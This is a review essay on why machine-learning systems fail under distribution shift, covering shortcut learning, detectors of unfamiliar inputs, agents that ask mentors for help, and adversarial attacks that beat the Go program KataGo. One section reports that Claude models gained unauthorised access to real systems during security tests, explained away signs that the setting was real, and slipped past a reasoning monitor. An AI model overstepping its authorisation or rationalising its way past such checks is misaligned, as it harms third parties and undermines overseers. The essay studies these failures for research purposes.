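The mathematical model assumes that a shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned, which is false when the shift reverses a shortcut. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many tests contain such failures but that the overall average hides them. The researchers trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. Across the models, accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on new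 ones had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a large set of new X-rays on which the correlation was as low as possible, and found 55,000 of the 71,433 (77%) on which it was −0.60. On these X-rays, models that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals' X-rays tended to be less accurate.

An invented example shows how both correlations can hold. Model B is more accurate than model A on familiar X-rays, and both are then tested on 100 new ones. On 75 of these, A gets 60 right and B gets 57. On the other 25, A gets 10 right and B gets 20. B gets more right overall, 77 to 70, although it is less accurate on the group of 75.

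Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. This addresses the concern that the search might succeed on any data because it looks for the most extreme set. In a test with sketches of objects, they could find a clearly negative correlation only on less than a tenth of the images. Difficulty alone does not explain the result, because the correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The researchers attribute the reversal to shortcuts, although a hospital that labelled its X-rays by different conventions might produce a similar reversal.

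If they are right, a single move to a new hospital causes some failures that shrink as models improve and others that grow, and these are unlikely to share a cause. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues state only that the line "can be" an artefact of pooling unlike examples. They also found no reversal in vision-language models not trained for the task, where the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 even on the selected images. They warn that this doesn't prove such models are robust, because the training data may have included both sets of images or neither.

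Other work suggests that the linear correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is partly a result of the choice of tests. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, most leading tests leave out harmful changes in shortcuts, and the correlation disappears when a test includes them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

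*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict a model's accuracy after a shift. The methods failed when a strong shortcut defined the subgroups in the data, but worked fairly well on subgroups without one. This, too, suggests that shortcut failures differ in kind from other failures under shift.

### Tests that adjust for overall accuracy

If different shifts share a cause, a model that does unexpectedly well on one should also do unexpectedly well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, looked for this pattern in two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They trained the models on at most 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on the familiar data and on seven unfamiliar data sets. They then predicted each unfamiliar score from the familiar score and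 checked whether the prediction errors rose and fell together.

The researchers found no consistent pattern. Results on two data sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative correlation for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar data set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

This is only moderate evidence against a single cause. The OPT models stayed close to 50% on three of the seven data sets, so changes in those scores must have been mostly noise, which would hide any common factor. The study also covers only one task and compares training stages of the same models, not separately built systems.

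Low agreement between tests can also have a different explanation. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions by picking out words from a passage. Earlier work had identified several shortcuts in these models, such as choosing words in the passage that are near words from the question. The researchers measured how much accuracy each model lost on questions where a shortcut didn't work, ranked the models by this loss, and compared the ranking with those from five unfamiliar data sets.

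The data sets differed widely in how well they exposed the shortcuts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between rankings was above 0.8 for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 0.09 for Natural Questions. At 0.09, the two rankings put a given pair of models in the same order about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The ordinary test on familiar data reached 0.70, much higher than Natural Questions.

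The researchers also trained new models on each unfamiliar data set, and these models learned largely the same shortcuts as models trained on the original data. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on the shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on the original data, even though TriviaQA was the best data set for exposing them.

The failures of these question-answering models have causes in common, but a researcher who relied on Natural Questions would have missed them. Weak correlations like those Boglioni and colleagues found therefore don't prove that the causes are separate. Strong correlations don't prove robustness either, because a model can do well on two data sets by using a shortcut that works on both.

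### Hard cases that are not rare

If rarity caused the failures, most of the cases a system handles badly should be rare ones. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured rarity and difficulty separately in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*. They trained a system to plan a walker's path through a city, using about 500 hours of street-walking videos from 30 cities. They then looked for rare episodes and hard episodes among 287,820 other ten-second episodes. An episode counted as rare if its combination of objects, positions and movements was among the rarest 5%. It counted as hard if the planned path was among the 3% furthest from the walker's real path, either on average or at the end point, and 4.92% of the episodes met this definition.

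Only 24.18% of the hard episodes were rare, and only 14.48% of the rare episodes were hard. These shares should be nearly equal because the two sets are almost the same size, so either one of the figures is wrong or the rare set was larger than stated. If rarity and difficulty were unrelated, each share would be about 5%, so rare episodes were roughly three to five times as likely to be hard as an average episode. But on either figure, at least three quarters of the hard episodes were not rare.

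Rarity therefore cannot be the whole cause. A team that collected more examples of only the rarest scenes would miss most of this system's worst errors and spend most of its effort on scenes the system already handled. Walking past a man carrying a ladder along an empty pavement is easy, though the sight may be rare. A crowd at a crossing is common and can still be hard, because the system has to predict what many people will do. Xia and colleagues also found that the typical fault varied by scene. The system mostly planned badly in dense crowds, broke rules near traffic signs, and mainly failed to predict movements and collisions around scooters and cyclists. Another AI model assigned these faults, and the researchers describe the links between scenes and faults as associations, not as a full account of the causes.

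Image questions give a similar result. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest kinds of question for people and among the hardest for models, and neither task is unusual.

The navigation study's measures have weaknesses that could bias its results in opposite directions. The rarity score adds up the rarity of an episode's features and divides by the square root of their number, so an episode with four times as many features of the same average rarity scores twice as high. The score therefore partly measures how crowded a scene is, and some of the link between rarity and difficulty may be a link between crowding and difficulty. The study may also have missed some rare cases, because a scene can be common in its listed features but rare in a way the list leaves out, such as a policeman waving people back.

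The definition of a hard episode is also loose, because it compares the plan with what one person happened to do. A sensible plan can look wrong if a walker stops to look in a shop window. The errors were small enough that few would have led to accidents. On a separate set of test episodes, the plans were off by an average of 29 centimetres in the hard cases and 9 centimetres overall.

Choosing training examples by difficulty did help. When Xia and colleagues retrained the system on hard episodes alone, its average error fell from 0.286 to 0.230 metres on the hard test cases but rose from 0.094 to 0.121 metres on all test cases. When they added randomly chosen episodes to the hard ones, the error was 0.217 metres on the hard cases and 0.093 metres on all cases. They did not retrain the system on the rare episodes, which would have shown more directly how much of the difficulty comes from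 rarity.

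## The view that surprises must be recognised and handled as they come

Proponents of the remaining view expect new situations to keep arriving however a system is trained, so they concentrate on what it does when it meets one. Their view doesn't depend on why systems fail. Some want the system to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and then stop, ask for help or fall back on a safe routine. Others want it to adapt by learning on the spot. The first approach fails if the system doesn't recognise that a situation is new, and experiments suggest that current systems often don't.

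### Why edge cases keep coming

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases. Some are strange objects, but many are ordinary things in a combination that changes what a driver should do. A car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding up a loose pole with the sign on it, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any large data set has people, poles and stop signs, but it may not have this combination.

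Koopman therefore argues that each edge case needs two responses. The operational response limits harm at the time, for example by slowing down and calling a remote assistant. The engineering response changes the system afterwards, ideally when the problem first appears rather than after an embarrassing news story. Patching is still part of this approach, but it can't be the only defence because it comes too late for the first encounter.

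Koopman's definition of an edge case is too broad. It covers anything under-represented in the training data, and Koopman adds that any mistake not due to faulty equipment is an edge case by definition. This rules out failures on things a system has seen often, yet Xia and colleagues found that most of their navigation system's worst errors were in scenes that were not rare. The practical argument for handling surprises as they come does not depend on the definition, since a car needs a safe response to its own mistakes whatever caused them.

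Plaut reaches a similar position by elimination. Developers can't train a system on every situation, partly because some don't exist yet. Constant human supervision would take one person per system, and that person might react too slowly. A second AI system could supervise the first, but it might fail in the same unfamiliar situations. Plaut therefore proposes that the system should request supervision when it is uncertain and act cautiously until help arrives, so that one person could supervise many systems.

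### An agent that asks a mentor for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in the video game CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and gave a reward of 10 only for reaching it. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The mentor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. At each step, the first agent either chose its own move or asked the mentor for one. The researchers ran every method on 1,000 levels.

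The agent gives each possible move a probability. One method had the agent ask for help whenever its highest probability fell below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold from the agent's record on its training levels. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked on about 20% of steps. With this method and with four similar ones, the agent did better than it did unaided, even when it asked rarely. However, it mostly asked once it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it passed the coin.

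Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector that learns what normal observations look like and scores how much a new one differs. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well as the better version of the detector, and much better than the methods based on the agent's uncertainty. The researchers suspect this is because some random requests came early, before the agent had made its mistake.

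Trinh and colleagues trained two request policies on the test levels themselves to see how much better a method could do. The first received the game image, and requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation. It requested help more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), and tended to do so near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The agent never needed to represent it during training, because going right was enough to succeed.

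Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability q at every step. With this method, the agent mostly asks on levels that it is failing to finish, because those levels last longer and the chance that it has asked within t steps is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. With q at 1%, that chance is 39% after 50 steps and 99% after 500. Several more sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut concedes that the fixed-probability method works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm.

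### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work, and why they fail

Most detectors rely on either the uncertainty or the internal features of a network trained to classify familiar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither can reliably show whether an input is of a new kind.

An uncertainty-based detector flags an input if the network's most probable label has a low probability. Suppose a network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs is given a picture of an aeroplane and scores it 4 for cat and 0 for dog. The usual formula turns these scores into a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰), or 98%, for cat. The network has no "neither" label, so the detector doesn't flag the aeroplane as unfamiliar. Familiar inputs can also produce uncertainty, such as a photograph of two objects where either label would be right.

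A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. This works only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because the training never required the network to tell the two apart. The detector ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

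Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. Suppose a fleet of cars had a detector with these rates, and one scene in 1,000 was of a new kind. Among 100,000 scenes, the detector would miss 60 of the 100 new ones and flag the other 40, along with 4,995 familiar ones. If each flag prompted a call to a remote assistant, fewer than 1% of the calls would concern anything new.

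The obvious remedies have the same problem. Developers can add a label for "something else", but they have to choose examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of other things. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Making models larger helps, but slowly. On one hard test, any detector using the features of a very large model trained on internet-scale data would still have had an error of over 5%.

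D'Amour and colleagues recommended groups of separately trained models for this purpose. These groups measure uncertainty about which rule fits the training data. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though new kinds of input remain just as unfamiliar. In an experiment with a related method, Li and colleagues found that detection became worse with more familiar data.

A detector could instead estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. But whether an input is likely to come from a new source also depends on how common it is in that source. Suppose familiar sensor readings are spread around 0 and new ones around 2, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the familiar curve, so a detector that uses only that curve has to treat them alike. Yet a reading of 2 is 7.4 times as probable under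 the new curve as under the familiar one, and a reading of −2 is about 400 times less probable.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs may also be the wrong goal. In snow, a car should ideally recognise the pedestrian, not just report that the image is unusual. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and handling them correctly as separate problems. The two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on unusual images, its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

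A system doesn't always err on unfamiliar inputs, as Xia and colleagues found with rare street scenes. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at predicting errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that the usual measures score these two abilities largely separately, although a system in use needs both. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that accuracy on familiar images didn't reliably indicate how well a network supported detection of unfamiliar ones, so choosing the most accurate model isn't a solution either.

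Results on predicting errors are somewhat more encouraging for language models. Plaut describes a study of 15 models in which the probability a model gave its answer to a multiple-choice question helped predict whether the answer was right, especially in more capable models. The probabilities were useful even in models tuned for chat, where they did not match actual accuracy. For example, if a model always gave 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones, its probabilities would be misleading, but a threshold of 85% would catch every error. Plaut acknowledges that multiple-choice questions are an easy setting for this, because people mostly use the models for longer tasks.

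### Whether any detector could always work

The failures of existing detectors don't rule out a better one, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no detector can work in every setting if it learns only from familiar examples. When the same input can come from a familiar or a new source, no rule can classify it correctly in both cases. Detection can be impossible even when the sources never overlap, because many different boundaries between them fit the same finite set of examples. They conclude that different settings need different detectors.

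Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They show that a detector can learn the boundary if every new input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It then never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. Detection is also learnable when the sources of familiar and new inputs don't overlap and the probabilities in one of them change smoothly from one input to the next. Without a gap or some such smoothness, keeping the sources separate is not enough.

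These conditions may hold for many standard tests, which would explain why detectors often do well on them. In practice, it is hard to find a measure of distance for which the gap exists. In raw pixels, a familiar street in fog may be far from every training example, while a stop sign on a loose pole is very close to one on a fixed pole. A useful measure would have to put the two signs far apart because they mean different things for the driver.

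### What a cautious system should do next

Noticing a surprise is only useful if the system has a safe response. Plaut illustrates the difficulty with two actions that the agent can't tell apart beforehand, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to none. An agent that learns only by trying things can't find out which is which until it is too late.

Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can solve this problem by asking a mentor for help when its situation is too unlike those it has learned to handle. Over time, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The second assumption is a large one, given how poorly real detectors perform.

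Another of Plaut's theorems replaces the mentor with a fallback action that earns nothing but does no harm. The agent acts normally near familiar situations, learns from the results, and uses the fallback further away. This works only if rewards don't drop suddenly. If acting earns at least 1 in a familiar situation, and rewards can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then acting can't cause a loss within a distance of 0.5. The argument fails if a slightly unfamiliar situation can be disastrous, as when a car mistakes a loose stop sign for a fixed one.

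For language models that use tools such as web browsers, the fallback may be to abandon the task. Plaut describes an experiment with 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, in which another model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Mentioning that they could quit, without telling them when to, raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not compare these instructions with a general reminder to be careful, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement.

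Robotaxi companies already use a form of this approach, in which cars request help from remote assistants. Koopman lists four conditions for this to be safe: the car must detect when it needs help, and the assistant must understand the scene, have the time and controls to resolve it, and avoid dangerous mistakes. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer. A power cut could also leave many cars needing help at once, with too few assistants to respond. Koopman considers the first condition far from met, because learning systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases.

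### Learning the new situation on the spot

A system that could learn quickly enough would need less help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it for almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. His measure covers a range of tasks and accounts for how hard it is to generalise to them and for the system's prior knowledge and experience.

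Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. A system with *local* generalisation can handle new examples from a known distribution, as an ordinary image classifier does. *Broad* generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, even in situations the system's developers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *Extreme* generalisation extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

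He also asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system. Suppose an engineer sees a car hit a mattress and writes a rule for mattresses. The car's later success with mattresses reflects the engineer's ability to learn, not the car's. By this standard, a patch can make a system more skilled without making it any better at handling surprises.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet proposed to measure this efficiency with abstract puzzles called ARC, and models' scores on later versions have risen steeply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for that class of puzzle. Fast learning also leaves a safety problem, because a system can do harm while it learns. For example, a car that can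 learn about floods from a single encounter still has to drive into a flood to do so. Chollet treats efficiency with respect to risk as a separate matter.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme on adaptation in the same year. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates assumptions about agents, their environment or how they interact, which is different from statistical rarity. If a bishop in chess suddenly moves like a knight, the situation is novel even though the board looks the same. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) describes one of the programme's projects, which planned to teach AI systems Monopoly and then change the rules.

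DARPA complained that developers of driverless cars dealt with novelty by retraining on miles of driving that included earlier surprises. It also objected that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves. In DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, some teams wrote software to generate surprises, such as a different board size or a new way to win, and other teams built agents to cope with them. DARPA planned 42 months of work in three phases, with a government team to check the results. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built the OpenMIND agent for SAIL-ON, credit teams at other institutions with making objective evaluation possible.

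This design would also suit a test of whether the failures share a cause, because nobody used the surprises in building the agents. However, the teams knew that something would change, whereas a driver on an ordinary morning has no such warning.

### Models that explained the evidence away

A system can also have evidence that its situation is new and fail to act on it. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

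In July, Anthropic described three of the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. In its new assessment, it identified biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to continue with the task as the faults.

The evidence of bias is strongest for the model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of it the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding work. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, so the model could read the evidence correctly but did so less often in the middle of a task. When Anthropic edited the record to make the surroundings look more real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

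The other models failed differently. An internal research model tested at length whether its surroundings were real and came to the wrong conclusion. It stopped immediately when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

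Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. In one simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The developers had not foreseen the situation either, since they had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

These cases are a problem for any scheme that relies on the system to decide when to ask. A detector that flagged every sign that the setting was real would not have helped if the model had then explained each one away. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning, accepted the claim that the setting was simulated and would have missed the most serious case. Plaut agrees that a system with the wrong goals might hide its uncertainty, and proposes training systems to be unsure of their own objective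 so that they have a reason to ask. No experiment described here tests whether that would work in the middle of a long task.

### Whether noticing a surprise takes a world model

Someone who thinks that learning systems lack a model of the world can object that this view assumes they have one. A system has to know where something belongs to notice that it is out of place. The CoinRun agent is the best evidence for the objection, since an agent that doesn't represent coins can't notice that one has moved. The network that confused dogs with cats had the same problem. In both cases, training had not required the system to learn the feature that later mattered. The same gap can make a system act wrongly and keep it from noticing that anything is wrong, so it will tend not to ask for help when it most needs it.

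The objection has less force when a surprise is obvious or has visible effects, because noticing a surprise can take less knowledge than understanding it. A car can stop when its camera goes dark without understanding why, and the CoinRun agent could ask for help simply because a level was taking too long. Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it, slowing down because something felt wrong, and only then seeing that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable too thin to notice at first.

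Recognising a surprise still takes some understanding of the situation. Koopman presumably sensed something odd because dogs don't usually stand like that, and a system that represented the dog only as an obstacle could not have noticed. A separate detector might supply what the driving system lacks, as the CoinRun policy that saw the game image did, though that policy had learned what to look for from the test levels. Trinh and colleagues recommend work on agents' internal representations, which brings the cautious branch close to the causal-model view. Adapting to a surprise takes more understanding than recognising it. A Monopoly player who hears that the rent on railway stations has doubled has recognised the change, but still has to work out which trades are now worth making.

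## Does repairing one failure repair others like it?

Developers can usually repair a failure once they know about it, but the repair often covers little beyond the cases they used to make it. The most thorough tests come from the board game Go, where a program far stronger than any human kept losing to variations of one simple trick. The best exception is a language model that was trained to explain why some actions are wrong, and then misbehaved less even in situations very different from the training examples.

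### The ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty crossing next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

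KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, the adversary, trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. Amateurs can beat the adversary, but after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo used, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner and left some stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if those stones no longer mattered, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer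 rules that KataGo had trained on, KataGo scored nothing for territory that still contained enemy stones, so the adversary won.

The researchers stopped this trick with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its completely secure territory. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. With 2,048 visits per move, the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one.

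They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched program, the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits.

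The rule against early passing did not create the weakness with rings, since the unpatched program had it too. The rule did not help with it either, so passing and rings look like separate defects. Failures with rings, however, may well share a cause, since the ring attack also beat several leading Go programs built by other teams. Human experts can carry out the attack without a computer.

### Three defences

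KataGo's developer began training it against the ring in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-made ring positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. According to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat the original ring adversary in 94.1% of games even without search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this kind of training eventually reduced the old adversary's wins to zero. But when they resumed training the adversary against the defended program, its win rate rose to 92%. The adversary needed only 8% of the computing used to train the defended program, and its new strategy was a slight variant of the old one.

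They also tried two other defences: nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. The table shows how ring attackers did after retraining against each system. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| System | Defence | Visits per move | Games the ring attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
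| KataGo, May 2023 | practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more such practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the attackers had different amounts of training. The December 2023 network had trained against rings more than twice as much as the May network, yet it lost more often at 4,096 visits. A low figure may therefore mean only that nobody had yet trained a good enough attacker.

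Practising on rings also left other weaknesses in place. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. The attacker induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but the attacker had arranged for Go's rule against recreating an earlier board position to block the recapture. This brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under the rule against repetition, and its network receives a map of the moves it forbids, so missing information can't explain the blunder. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

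In each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could beat the improved KataGo or reached its compute limit. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it practised on and still beat the earlier ones. But the last adversary, which trained against the finished program, won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits and up to 90% when it used fewer.

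All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. People find these differences subtle and the defence about equally easy in every case. Tseng and colleagues write that a person can easily tell a novice how to defend. Training KataGo on some rings didn't reliably prepare it for the next variant. If the ring failures share a cause, such as a faulty general method of judging whether a group is safe, the training seems to have taught KataGo exceptions to that method without replacing it.

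*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training could fix, or so many flaws that a new attack would always be possible. Later results fit neither description exactly. Researchers have found only a few kinds of weakness, but one of them has many variants, and nobody has eliminated it through training.

### What the patches achieved

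The patches gave KataGo partial protection. The patched versions lost 27–56% of games at 65,536 visits. The unpatched version would probably have lost between 72% and 97% there, since it lost 97% at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker that had no access to the intermediate versions from the nine rounds. It too learned to use a ring. Trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the final program, it won 81% of games against that program at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help. By contrast, the original attacker learned to beat the unpatched program at high search levels soon after learning to beat it at low ones.

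Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. The researchers conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Nine rounds were not enough, however, and a developer who lacks the computing to generate the attacks can't make the patches.

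### Why the researchers suspect self-play

KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network caused the failure. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. It may have learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on a ring stretching across the board.

To test whether convolutional networks were the cause, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer, a type of network in which any point on the board can directly influence the evaluation of any other. By their estimate, it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The new program also misjudged rings on boards as small as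 11×11. Convolutional networks therefore can't be the only cause, though the researchers say a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

They suspect that self-play is the cause instead. A program that only plays itself trains on the positions that it and an equal opponent steer towards. If neither side builds rings, misjudging them never loses a game, so training doesn't correct the error. Rings are then a corner case in the training mix, and an attacker who builds one in every game causes a distribution shift.

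The suspicion comes from ruling out other explanations, and Tseng and colleagues concede that deep learning more generally could be at fault. They recommend training a program against a varied population of strategies, but did not test any method that does this.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide some evidence that self-play is not essential to the failure. They trained two networks, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players. Each network played 720 games against the original ring adversary, from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed one lost 24%. They may have failed without self-play because rings that large are also rare in human games.

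The mixed design also helped with ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board. Ju and colleagues froze both networks and trained a small additional output to predict from their internal features whether the chased stones would escape. This output was right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. One change thus improved performance on two patterns that span the board, as one would expect if poor use of distant information contributed to both failures. But the mixed network was also a better player overall, winning 61% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional one. Ju and colleagues also did not retrain the attacker against the mixed network. Retrained attackers beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested, so the mixed network's success against the old attacker is weak evidence of how it would do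 against a new one.

### Removing shortcuts one at a time

In image recognition, a repair can also make other cases worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one misleading cue could increase its reliance on another. Their test pictures of cars contain two such cues, the background and a nearby object. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) applied a standard remedy to these pictures. The remedy, which gives extra weight to the training examples that a first model got wrong, eliminated the errors due to the background but increased those due to the object.

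Alavi explains the effect with a model in which each feature votes for an answer. In one version, a feature that is right with probability p in training has a voting weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a system is trained to recognise birds, and their shape gives the right answer in 88% of training pictures, the background in 82% and a watermark in 95%. The weights are then about 2, 1.5 and 2.9. The table shows the total vote for the right answer on pictures where the shape is correct, so a negative number means a mistake.

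| Picture | No repair | Background repaired | Watermark repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues help | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Only the background misleads | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 0.6 | −0.9 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −2.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 2 |

After the background repair, the system starts making mistakes on pictures where only the watermark is misleading. The watermark has the same weight as before, but the shape can't outweigh it without the background. Repairing the watermark alone would have been enough, because the shape outweighs the background. Alavi proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst kind of picture never falls as developers repair more shortcuts, though it can fall on other kinds.

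Experiments with real photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds showed the same pattern. Removing the background shortcut raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%.

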